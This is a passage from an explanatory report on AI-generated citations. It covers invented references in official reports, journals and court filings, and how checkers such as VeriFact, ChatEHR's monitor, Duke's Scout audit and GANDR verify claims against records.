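If larger models also rely on matching names, that cue would be of little use in a case file. Ms Doyle's name could appear in every record, so it wouldn't help the model tell the ledger from the letter. Asking the model where it got a figure wouldn't establish the source either, because its reply would also be predicted text.

### Citation veneer

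Harada gives each answer a six-letter tag to detect citation veneer, where an answer looks well sourced but is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. Each letter stands for a property and is capitalized if the answer has it.

| Letter | A capital means |
|---|---|
| C | The answer is correct and leaves out nothing essential |
| E | The cited source supports the answer |
| N | Every number the answer needs is there and agrees with the source |
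| H | The answer uses hedging words such as "may" |
| O | The answer has promotional or decorative styling |
| V | Veneer: the source supports the answer (E), but the answer is wrong (c) |

Suppose again that the clerk typed £450 into the ledger for a payment of £540. The claim that Ms Doyle paid £450 would get the tag cENhoV, because the ledger supports the wrong figure. Veneer can also come from an omission. If a guideline gives a normal dose and a lower one for people with kidney disease, an answer that cites it but gives only the normal dose is supported by the guideline but wrong for some patients.

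The V covers fewer cases than the definition of veneer. If the tribunal officer linked Mr Harker's letter to the claim that he accepts the January date, the tag would be cenhov, with no capital V, because the letter doesn't support the claim. Most people would call that veneer too. A reviewer who uses the tags should therefore look for every answer with a small c or a small e, as well as those with a V.

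Harada tried the tags on scripted answers to 120 questions about a fictional guideline. Answers in a "rushed" style had a supporting source 93% of the time but were correct only 73% of the time. 26% were tagged V, which works out to 31 of the 32 wrong answers. No live model wrote these answers, so the figures illustrate how the tag works but don't measure how often veneer occurs. Harada assigned every label alone.

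A larger obstacle is that scoring the C requires knowing the right answer. Harada had prepared an answer for each question. A hospital can do the same when it tests a tool before buying it, but a reviewer with a new file can score only the E and part of the N.

Kang and colleagues' comparison offers some evidence from real products. Eight clinicians marked answers for unsafe advice without knowing which tool had written them. OpenEvidence, with its 47 verifiable references, received 39 of the 78 warnings and five of the nine severe ones. Those five came from three misjudgements, including a recommendation of routine hormone treatment before surgery for a milder form of the condition. Gemini, with its vague references, received two mild warnings. Specialists and parents both ranked Gemini's answers highest, so the answers weren't safe merely because they lacked content.

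This may not be veneer in Harada's strict sense, because Kang and colleagues checked that the papers existed but not whether they supported the advice. OpenEvidence could have misread good papers or relied on poor ones. Either way, a parent who looked up all 47 references would have found every one without learning that some of the advice was unsafe.

### Whether a reference gives the reviewer somewhere to start

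One defence of unchecked references is that even an imperfect one gives the reader somewhere to start, which is often true of research on the open web. About six in seven of the faulty references that Bernstein and colleagues found named a real study, which a reader could usually find within a few minutes from the title or authors. A page on the right topic is useful to someone who intends to read it anyway, even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

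In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five recent tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, and compared the results with a published list of 102. The best tool, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, Codex found 82. Forty-two real articles are a good start for a researcher who knows the list is incomplete. One of the other tools reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the rest. The researchers advise treating an AI-written review as a list of claims to verify, not a draft.

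The defence works here because nobody has a complete list of the sources, so an imprecise reference can lead the reader to a source they didn't know about. The reader also has the time, skill and library access to follow it up, and a mistake wastes an hour at most. Many readers lack those advantages. *When fluency outpaces provenance* observes that users have to do the checking, and only after they have received a convenient answer, and that people looking for health information may have neither the time nor the access to do it. References may also make people trust an answer more, which a later section covers.

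The defence that an imperfect reference is better than none is much weaker in a closed case file. The system received every record before it wrote the summary, so the fair comparison is with a link that it could have made and checked. To check a link, it only has to look up "record 7" in its own list, while a system that cites web pages has to send a request to somebody else's website and may not get a clear reply.

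A wrong reference also does more harm in a closed file. Suppose an asylum summary cites page 12 for the brother's arrest, but page 12 doesn't mention it. The caseworker now has to search the rest of the transcript, as if the summary had given no reference. A less patient caseworker may assume that the page number is a slip and accept that the arrest happened.

A checked link still leaves reviewers some of this work, but it opens the passage immediately, so they can spot a mismatch in seconds. If the model also had to supply an exact quotation, software could search the whole file for those words and correct a wrong page number.

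Unchecked references are still reasonable in a few closed files. If a file has only three records, the officer can read them all in a minute, and "see the letter of 11 March" saves a little time even if it's sometimes wrong. An office whose scanned letters have no searchable text may also be better off with page numbers from the model than with none, provided that the summary marks each one "not checked".

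## Invented references in official reports, journals and court filings

In 2025 and 2026, several government documents, consultants' reports and medical papers turned out to contain references that their authors had not looked up, although readers usually assume that authors do this. South Africa withdrew a draft policy when the problem came out. The US health department defended its policy in court, but a judge blocked it.

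### Seven references behind a US health policy

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. By law, about three quarters of the grant money must go to "replicating programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation". On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants would have to include abstinence education and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled most of the existing grants, 53 of 67 according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds*.

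It isn't clear who drafted the notices or whether they used AI. The Office of Population Affairs, which runs the programme within HHS, was the obvious place to check them. For most of the programme's history, HHS had also used an evidence review to decide which teaching methods counted as proven. Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026), a brief for the organisations that later sued, likens this review to expert peer review and points out that the new notice for proven programmes doesn't mention the evidence review. Reviewers assessing the evidence for body literacy would have asked for the studies and probably discovered that some didn't exist.

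The other side's lawyers discovered it instead. Two county governments, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued on 14 July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven references HHS gave for body literacy and described the results in a sworn statement. The fullest account is Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

| References | What Talmor found |
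|---|---|
| 2 | The articles appear to be completely made up |
| 3 | The authors are real and published work with similar titles, but not in the journals that HHS named |
| 2 | Not challenged |

Talmor also looked for the real articles that HHS might have meant, and these didn't support the claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions about sex. Another reviewed family-planning methods based on tracking fertility. HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent". So two references led nowhere, and the others she challenged failed the support test even after she had repaired them. (Crosscheck also writes that five of the references "were not real", which overstates it, because only two were wholly invented.)

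On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. In the accompanying opinion, quoted in Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, the judge called such references "a hallmark of AI generated citations". This is an inference from the pattern of errors, not a finding that anyone at HHS used AI, but it is reasonable because language models often produce nearly correct titles with real authors.

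The references weren't the only reason for the ruling, and the policy might well have failed in court even if all seven had been correct. The judge found that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for government action without adequate reasons. HHS seemed to have imposed, without explanation, conditions that Congress didn't intend. There was also unrebutted evidence that teaching only abstinence generally fails to delay sex or reduce pregnancy.

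HHS had argued that a court shouldn't review the notices before any grant was made, because they were only invitations to apply. HHS's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) adds that the department "considered the available evidence", which can't have included the two articles that don't exist. HHS did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026).

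The organisations that had lost their grants didn't get the money back, although HealthDay's title suggests that the ruling saved the grants. Langreo (2026) explains in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* that the judge thought a different court should probably deal with the cancelled grants. With less than a week of the financial year left, HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million Congress provided, according to a letter from members of Congress reported in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). A Montana organisation that had been teaching in 21 counties expected to lay off staff. On the last day of the year, HHS gave the consulting firm Guidehouse a contract worth up to $86.1 million for adolescent services. One of the counties is challenging the contract, though IBTimes UK notes that public records don't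 show whether the money came from the cancelled grants.

These losses came from the cancellations, which HHS justified by objecting to the lessons' content. The invented references supported the new rules. HHS planned to award about 61 grants under those rules, and if nobody had checked the references, every recipient would have had to teach body literacy.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy in April 2026. According to the news site iAfrica, the civil rights group Article One identified at least six of the 67 sources in the policy's bibliography as AI hallucinations in a letter. The newspaper News24 reported that several of the cited journals were "completely fictitious".

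The government withdrew the draft before the end of the month. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so the department did have people whose job was to check the document. One of them could have looked up all 67 titles in perhaps a day, and an invented journal is easier to spot than an invented article in a real one.

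Six out of 67 is 9%, a much smaller share than HHS's five out of seven, but South Africa's response was far more drastic. A draft is easier to withdraw than a policy already in force, and a government can't credibly ask others to use AI responsibly in a document where it hasn't done so itself. According to iAfrica, this was the first time a government had formally withdrawn an official document because of AI hallucinations.

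The six are also a minimum, because a search for missing titles would not have caught a source that exists but doesn't support the policy. HHS's misattributed articles suggest that such sources can appear alongside invented ones.

### Reports by consultants and an EU agency

iAfrica describes invented references in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department, and in two reports on computer security threats by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* describes the same problem in a report on AI agents by KPMG, another consulting firm.

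| Report | Faulty references | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia, 2025 | Fake references and quotations, by the critics' account | Academics |
| ENISA, two reports, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Researchers at a German university |
| KPMG | 40 of 45 | GPTZero, which sells software to detect AI-written text |

The last two counts aren't comparable. GPTZero counted only the references that accurately pointed to a real source, and found five out of 45. The other 40 range from complete inventions to real sources with a paraphrased title or the wrong author. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many faulty references, but anyone can check its count by looking up all 45.

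GPTZero also argues that the pattern of errors points to AI, because a person wouldn't consistently paraphrase titles or mistake topics for authors. Deloitte confirmed to the Australian government that generative AI tools had caused errors in some footnotes and in the reference list. It republished the report with corrections and refunded part of its fee. ENISA also admitted the problem.

A second Deloitte report, 526 pages on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, also contained fake citations. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government has since changed its contract terms so that bidders must disclose every intended use of AI. Buyers can be more careful when they know AI was used, but someone still has to check the citations. A buyer would learn more by requiring the supplier to deliver a copy of each source with the relevant passage marked, because the supplier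 can't do this for an article that doesn't exist.

### How common they are in medical journals

Outsiders found all the errors above because they had a reason to look, so these cases can't show how common invented references are. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues tried to measure this for biomedical research in an audit published in The Lancet. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes their method.

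Researchers took 2.47 million papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive, and searched for the titles of the papers' references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of these four databases. Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 met this definition, or about one in 24,000. These references appeared in 2,810 papers, or about one in 880.

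The rate of fabricated references stayed at about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 51.3 by the end of 2025, more than twelve times the starting level. In the first seven weeks of 2026 it was 56.9. If affected papers still averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, as they did over the whole period, about one paper in 250 now contains at least one.

Even the latest rate is far below the rates at which models invent references in tests. Most authors presumably still collect their references in other ways, or look up the ones a model gives them.

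Topaz and colleagues suspect that language models, which came into wide use from late 2022, caused the rise in invented references. They attribute the delay before the rise to the 100 to 200 days a paper usually takes to go from submission to publication. This explains only part of the delay, because 200 days after the end of 2022 is mid-2023, a year before the rise. The rest may be the time researchers took to start using these tools for writing.

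A reference can be real even if four databases don't list its title. For example, if a surgeon cites a talk given at a Polish conference in 1978 and translates its title into English, the databases might not list it under the English title. Searches could also miss reports, old books and titles with a bad misprint.

The test also misses some invented references. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and journal would pass, because the audit searched for the title. HHS's three misattributed articles had titles close to real ones, so they could have passed or failed depending on how exact a match the software required. Google Scholar also lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented article could pass once enough people have cited it.

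If real but unlisted works were as common in 2026 as in 2023, they would explain at most about four of the 56.9 references per 10,000 papers. They may have become somewhat more common, because databases need time to list new publications and the newest papers cite the newest work. But the rise began in mid-2024, and the databases had well over a year to list anything cited then. The increase is therefore more certain than the total of 4,046.

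Topaz and colleagues don't rule out that the increase came from changes in how databases index papers, or from more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. They found two authors who appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total and covered subjects as far from surgery as gut bacteria. Paper mills may also use language models, so the paper-mill and language-model explanations overlap.

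At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and had done nothing about the other 98.4%. The audit recommends that journals check references automatically before peer review and screen the papers they have already published. The preprint server arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources.

### Court filings

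Lawyers have been filing invented references since at least 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers gave a federal court in New York a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Someone is more likely to catch an invented reference in court than in most other places. Opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses, decisions are indexed in databases they already use, and a judge can order the side that cited a decision to produce a copy. Talmor checked the HHS notices only because the policy had ended up in court. When asylum claimants can't see the summaries of their own interviews, no opposing lawyer reads the references in those summaries.

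Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with AI-invented material. It includes only what judges notice and write about, so it misses any invention that nobody looked up. A plateau in new entries is also hard to interpret, because lawyers may have started to check their references or judges may have stopped commenting on a fault that no longer surprises them. To find out which, somebody would have to look up every reference in a random sample of filings, as Topaz and colleagues did for papers.

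### The harm to readers

An invented reference can hide a lack of evidence. The law required proven programmes, yet HHS acknowledged in the notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Without references, a reader would have asked how anyone knew that body literacy worked. Elsewhere in the same notices, by contrast, HHS wanted young men to learn how repeated arousal "may affect neural development" and gave no source. Public Citizen's brief deals with that and the other new lesson requirements in one sentence, which points out that HHS cited nothing.

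A search for an invented article has no natural end, because each failure might mean only that the reader looked in the wrong place. The body literacy references needed a sworn statement. Topaz and colleagues searched four databases before calling a title fabricated. Talmor had to check the journals, look for similar articles by the same authors, and compare those with HHS's claims. A model can write seven references in a few seconds, so nearly all the work falls on the people who check them.

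Reviewers often don't check a reference if it looks right. In one urology paper from the audit, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were fabricated, and all 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical subject. A peer reviewer who reads the list to see whether it covers the field would find nothing odd. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz describes how an AI tool added a fake reference to one of his own papers while polishing it. The reference got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed it. Topaz had been studying AI for 15 years, so even experts in the technology can miss a fake reference.

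Other authors may then repeat the reference. In the audit, the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles, which summarise the research on a question, than in other papers. Committees that write guidelines for doctors rely on reviews. Topaz told CBS News that a doctor could be choosing a treatment "based on studies that never existed". This harm is plausible, but the audit didn't trace a fabricated reference into a guideline or to a patient. GPTZero similarly worries that journalists may cite the KPMG report and that language models may pick it up as a source.

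An invented reference is harder to catch once other documents repeat the claim it supports. Someone who reads the claim in a guideline will usually look up the review that the guideline cites, find that it exists and stop there, without discovering that the review cites an invented study.

### "Formatting issues"

When faulty references are found, authors often say the errors are minor. In May 2025 The Washington Post and others found faulty references in a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again commission, which the US health secretary led. Some of the cited studies didn't exist, and some web addresses contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves behind. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared a few hours later.

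Some faulty references really are formatting errors. At least 21 of the links in the report's 522 footnotes led to dead pages. A dead link may once have led to a real page, and a corrected address would fix it. Crosscheck's article on the HHS ruling makes another honest mistake, crediting a quotation about the grant programme to the federal appeals court in Washington when it comes from the appeals court for the western states. A reader can find the quotation, and it still supports the point.

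A fair test of the formatting-error excuse is whether the reference, once corrected, leads to a source that supports the claim. A reference to a study that doesn't exist can't pass. The real articles behind HHS's three misattributed references turned out to be about something else, although the references looked like formatting errors at first because the authors were real and only the titles and journals seemed wrong. Nobody can tell which kind of error they have until they find the source and read it.

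A better defence is that the conclusions don't depend on the faulty references. This could easily be true of ENISA's report, where researchers faulted 26 of the 492 footnotes, or about 5%. It might be true of South Africa's draft, since a country can want an ethics board for reasons that need no academic source. It's much harder to believe of HHS's claim about abstinence, which is a factual statement about what happens to girls who take certain lessons. The share of bad references is a poor guide to whether a conclusion depends on them. If one of ENISA's 26 was the only support for a warning about a particular attack, that warning now has no evidence behind it, however sound the other footnotes are.

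An author who says that removing an invented reference changes nothing also admits, perhaps unintentionally, that the conclusion did not depend on it. Topaz says these mishaps arise when an author states a fact and then asks an AI tool for a citation. In that case the conclusion came before the reference, and the author still has to explain where it came from.

Quick corrections don't show whether the conclusions still stand. In a few hours, an author can delete a reference or find another article that agrees with the sentence, but probably can't reconsider whether the sentence is true. To show that the conclusions stand, the author could publish a list of the removed references, with the claim that each one supported and the evidence that supports it now. Some claims would have no such evidence, and the author would have to withdraw them.

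## Software that checks whether the record supports the claim

The invented references in official reports were found because somebody looked up the sources, but few reviewers have time to do that for every claim in a summary. In a Stanford study, clinicians took an average of about two and a half minutes to check each statement about a patient against the patient's notes. At that pace, checking a Scout answer with 37 claims would take about an hour and a half. Passage links would shorten the work, but an automated checker is faster still. *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which a language model graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

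### How VeriFact checks a summary

The Stanford checks were part of a test of VeriFact (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a system that compares text about a patient with the patient's own record. A language model first rewrites the summary as short statements that each make one claim. "The patient was extubated and transferred to the floor" would become two statements. The system splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores each resulting fact with the note's type, author and time.

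For each claim, the system then searches the stored facts by meaning and by shared words, and a second model ranks the results. The best versions kept the top 50 facts. A language model compares the claim with those facts, chooses one of three verdicts and writes a short explanation. "Supported" means the facts fully back the claim, "not supported" means they contradict it or back only part of it, and "not addressed" means they don't mention it.

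In one example, VeriFact split an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct into 30 claims and accepted 27. One of the three it did not accept was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. A hurried reviewer who followed a link to those notes might well accept the claim, because they do mention a breathing tube.

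VeriFact also rejected the claim that the man had a history of heart muscle disease, because the facts it had retrieved didn't mention one. That is weaker evidence of an error, since the history could be in a note that the search missed.

The test set covers 100 patients from a Boston hospital, each with one summary by a doctor and one by a language model. Its final version, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label stood. If all three disagreed, two more clinicians labelled it. If those two also disagreed, they agreed on a label through discussion with a third clinician.

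### What 93.2% agreement means

The final study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in December 2025. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdict on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the researchers concluded that automated checking can be more consistent than manual review.

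These percentages measure agreement with different things, so they don't show that VeriFact is better than a clinician. The 88.5% is how often one clinician agreed with another, and either of them may be wrong. The 93.2% is how often VeriFact agreed with the majority verdict, which one clinician's mistake usually doesn't change. If two clinicians accept a claim and the third rejects it, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a checker that accepts the claim scores 100% on it.

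A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each clinician is right 94% of the time, that their mistakes are independent and that there are only two possible verdicts. Two clinicians will then agree on about 89% of claims:

0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887

The majority of three will be right more often, about 99% of the time:

0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 0.990

A fourth clinician, no better than the others, would agree with that majority on about 93% of claims, which is roughly VeriFact's score. This estimate assumes that clinicians make mistakes independently, but some claims are hard for everyone. A proper test would score each clinician against a verdict reached without them. Other researchers could do this, since the published dataset includes the individual labels.

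The early version of the study had a second mismatch, because VeriFact's best score, 92.7%, was for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims. Clinicians agreed on whole sentences 84.7% of the time. On single claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians even before allowing for the easier target.

High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every claim is true. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, four physicians all agreed in 85% of cases, but they scored only 0.16 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. The researchers explain that almost all the answers were correct, which made chance agreement likely.

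Clinicians agreed far less about errors, so their verdicts are least certain on the claims that a checker is supposed to catch. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on single claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Choosing claims this way lowers the figure. But when three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so all three probably seldom rejected a claim together.

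### ChatEHR's error rates

Stanford uses an adapted version of VeriFact to monitor ChatEHR, a chat tool that answers staff questions from a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on 719 summaries from September to December 2025. The checker found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. A hallucination here is a statement with no basis in the retrieved text, such as a procedure that no note mentions. An inaccuracy contradicts the text, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. Half the summaries had no more than one such error.

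The adapted method skips the rewriting step. Software cuts the summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and finds up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the retrieved text supports every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person, or misread care plans.

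Users couldn't easily find these errors, because ChatEHR didn't yet link its claims to the record. Stanford plans to add automatic citations. The averages are the checker's own counts, so they include its false alarms. An audit at Duke, where the checker used prompts with the same wording, suggests there could be many false alarms.

### The audit of Scout's checker

Duke's checker used GPT-4.1 to examine Scout's answers to the 70 trial tasks and flagged 51 errors. Gao and colleagues then checked all 187 claims in five of the answers by hand. The checker had accepted 170 of these claims and flagged 17. All 170 accepted claims were right, but 11 of the 17 flags were wrong because the chart supported the claim.

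The *precision* of the flags, the share that point to an unsupported claim, was therefore 6 out of 17, or 35%. Their *recall*, the share of unsupported claims that the checker flagged, was 6 out of 6. A reviewer who read only the flagged claims would have read 17 claims instead of 187, or 91% fewer, and still seen all 6 unsupported ones.

Overall agreement with the human reviewers would have been a poor measure of this checker. It agreed with them on 176 claims (94%), while a checker that accepted every claim would have agreed on 181 (97%).

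The checker raised some false alarms because it failed to find evidence that Scout had cited correctly. It raised others over harmless rewording or missing details that nobody had asked for. One explanation contradicted itself by listing a patient's gum disease as impossible to verify in detail and then confirming it from the problem list.

The real errors mostly involved outdated information or symptoms in the wrong category. Two of the six unsupported claims were true but lacked the right citation, so only four of the 17 flags identified a false statement.

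Five answers are far too few to establish that the checker is safe. They contained only six unsupported claims, and a checker that misses a third of all errors would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The five answers were also atypical. They produced 17 of the 51 flags, or 3.4 each, while the other 65 averaged about 0.5.

If the same share of ChatEHR's flags were wrong, its 2.33 errors per summary would fall to about 0.8. This is only an illustration, because Stanford used a different model as the judge and a different tool wrote the summaries.

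Duke's checker can also accept a claim that its linked passages don't support. It first compares the claim with the passages Scout cited and, if they don't support it, tries again with the full text of the relevant documents. This is reasonable for counting false statements, but a reviewer who relies on links would also need the result of the first comparison.

### A legal checker that separates resolving from supporting

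*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers legal questions from retrieved passages. Ordinary software tests whether each citation resolves, and a language model called the Critic separately judges whether the passages support the draft answer. The Critic receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning that produced the draft.

In one example, an answer included the claim that a marketing agreement doesn't address who owns intellectual property, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The cited clause existed, but the Critic marked the claim unsupported. Claims like this are hard for any checker to verify, because no single clause can show that a whole contract leaves out a subject.

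GANDR's main accuracy score, 70.8%, covers only the first test. An answer counts as correct if it reaches the right conclusion and all its citations resolve, even if the cited passages don't support the claims.

Two people with legal training tested the Critic's judgement of support by labelling 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. On the 131 claims where they agreed, the Critic's flags had a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875. Only one set of counts fits those figures, so we can compare the counts with Duke's.

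| | Scout's checker | GANDR's Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claims compared | 187 | 131 |
| Flagged, and not fully supported | 6 | 77 |
| Flagged, but supported | 11 | 19 |
| Accepted, and supported | 170 | 24 |
| Accepted, but not fully supported | 0 | 11 |
| Precision of flags | 35% | 80% |
| Recall of flags | 100% | 88% |

GANDR's flags look much more trustworthy, but 11 of the 35 claims that the Critic accepted (31%) lacked full support. Sampling explains part of the contrast. Duke's reviewers included every claim in five answers. Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers from each of the Critic's four verdicts, three of which count as flags, so they had few accepted claims in which to find a missed error.

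In ordinary use, recall could be much lower than 88%. Suppose the Critic accepts 80 claims out of 100 and flags 20. At the error rates in the table, about 25 of the accepted claims (31%) and 16 of the flagged ones would lack full support. The Critic would then have flagged 16 of 41 such claims, a recall of 39%. This figure is a warning more than an estimate, because the 31% comes from only 35 claims and counts partial support as failure.

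The Critic was also poor at identifying the type of fault. Its label for a claim (supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited) matched the human label only 46% of the time. Qian and colleagues therefore advise readers to rely on the flag but treat the label as a suggestion.

They also found a reason not to let a checker rewrite answers by itself. When GANDR had to keep rewriting until 95% of the claims passed the support check, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%, because the answers got worse with each round.

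### Errors that pass the check

A checker compares a summary with the record, so it will accept an error that the record already contains. *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries and gave them to nine language models. Several models treated the recommendation as genuine medical guidance. If a summary repeated it, even a checker that made no mistakes in reading the record would find support for it there.

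Outdated notes cause a similar problem. Suppose a note from 2022 lists a penicillin allergy and a test in 2025 rules it out. A summary that calls the patient allergic could still cite the 2022 note. VeriFact gives its judge the time of each note, but it did no better when the facts were listed in date order with their times than when they were listed in order of relevance. Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of the times.

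The checker reads only what its search returns, so it may never receive the later note. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) separates mistakes in the search from mistakes in reading the evidence. The distinction is useful because a better language model won't fix a search that missed the allergy test.

Software can also miss claims when it splits the text, and those claims are never checked. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, compared models that extract claims from reviews of scientific papers. On a scale that combines precision and recall, the cheap model they chose scored 0.707 and the best alternative 0.915. The cheap model's precision was 0.889, which implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their own recall figure is an upper bound because their annotators saw only the claims that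 the software had extracted.

Splitting a summary into separate claims can also create false ones. One summary in VeriFact's tests listed several scans, then several conditions the scans had ruled out. The software turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes.

Checkers that start from the summary's claims, such as VeriFact, can't detect omissions. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that when physicians at Stanford gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries from another tool, omissions were the most common fault, noted in 25% of summaries, followed by inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

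*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a check for omissions in which clinicians list the key facts for a patient and several language models vote on whether the summary includes each one. After correction for chance, the models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. This works well for testing a tool on a fixed set of patients, but for a new file, somebody would have to read the records and write the list first, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

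The writer and the checker may also make the same mistake. In Chung and colleagues' tests, one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, so if it misread an abbreviation while writing, it could misread it again while checking. GANDR's Critic also runs on the same model as the writer.

Using several different models to check claims helps. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, the share of claims that models accepted but experts rejected fell as more models were added to the panel. But extra models can't correct a fault in the evidence they all receive. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a separate, stronger model to judge the first checker's decisions, but gave it the same retrieved passages. If the search had missed a crucial passage, neither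 model would have detected the omission.

A model judge may also favour text written by AI. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* found no sign of this bias when a physician reviewed a model's verdicts on AI and human diagnoses for 37 patients, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

### Whether to label claims "verified"

The reviewer's screen could mark every claim that passes as "verified", or it could mark only the doubtful ones. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that takes the first approach when looking for symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes. It gives a positive finding the status "VERIFIED" if the note contains matching text and a language model classifies that text as applying to the patient.

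The Duke audit gives this approach some support. A reviewer with six minutes will skip most of a summary's 37 claims whatever the screen shows, and it is better to skip the 34 that passed than 34 at random. A label also shows that the software checked the claim. If the screen marks only doubtful claims, an unmarked claim may have passed, or the software may have dropped it when splitting the text. Readers will probably take the absence of a flag as approval anyway, so the system might as well show which claims passed.

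The label "verified" suggests more than the check can establish. In the rent summary, claim 3 would pass because the phone note records Ms Doyle saying that she told Mr Harker in January. An officer who sees "verified" beside the claim could easily conclude that she did tell him, which is the point in dispute. Although accurate, the label would push the officer towards the wrong decision, and the summary would still omit Mr Harker's denial.

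A wrong "verified" label also does more damage than a wrong flag, because it removes the reviewer's reason to click, while a wrong flag takes only one click and a few seconds of reading. The label that click to inspect gives for a similarity of 0.70 had the same weakness. False alarms become a problem if there are so many that reviewers ignore them, and a precision of 35% is uncomfortably low. But Duke's checker raised only three or four flags even in the heavily flagged answers, and a clinician could look those up in a few minutes.

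Flagging only the doubtful claims is therefore the better default, provided that the screen also marks any text the software didn't check. Firm labels should be limited to facts that ordinary software can establish. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a fixed rule to test whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, and a language model to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. An office can vouch for the label "Quotation found in letter of 11 March", but "Supported" would give only the model's opinion.

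An office that still wants a "verified" label should first measure how often its checker accepts a bad claim. Auditing only the flagged claims can't reveal this. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, a clinical expert judged 100 accepted claims, including all 11 that the second model had disputed, without seeing any model's verdict. A strong guarantee would require a larger sample, since even 300 randomly chosen accepted claims with no errors would show only that the true error rate is probably below 1%. Reviewers could collect that evidence as they work if the system prompted them to check a few randomly chosen accepted claims in each summary, without revealing that those claims had passed.

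## What human reviewers do with the links

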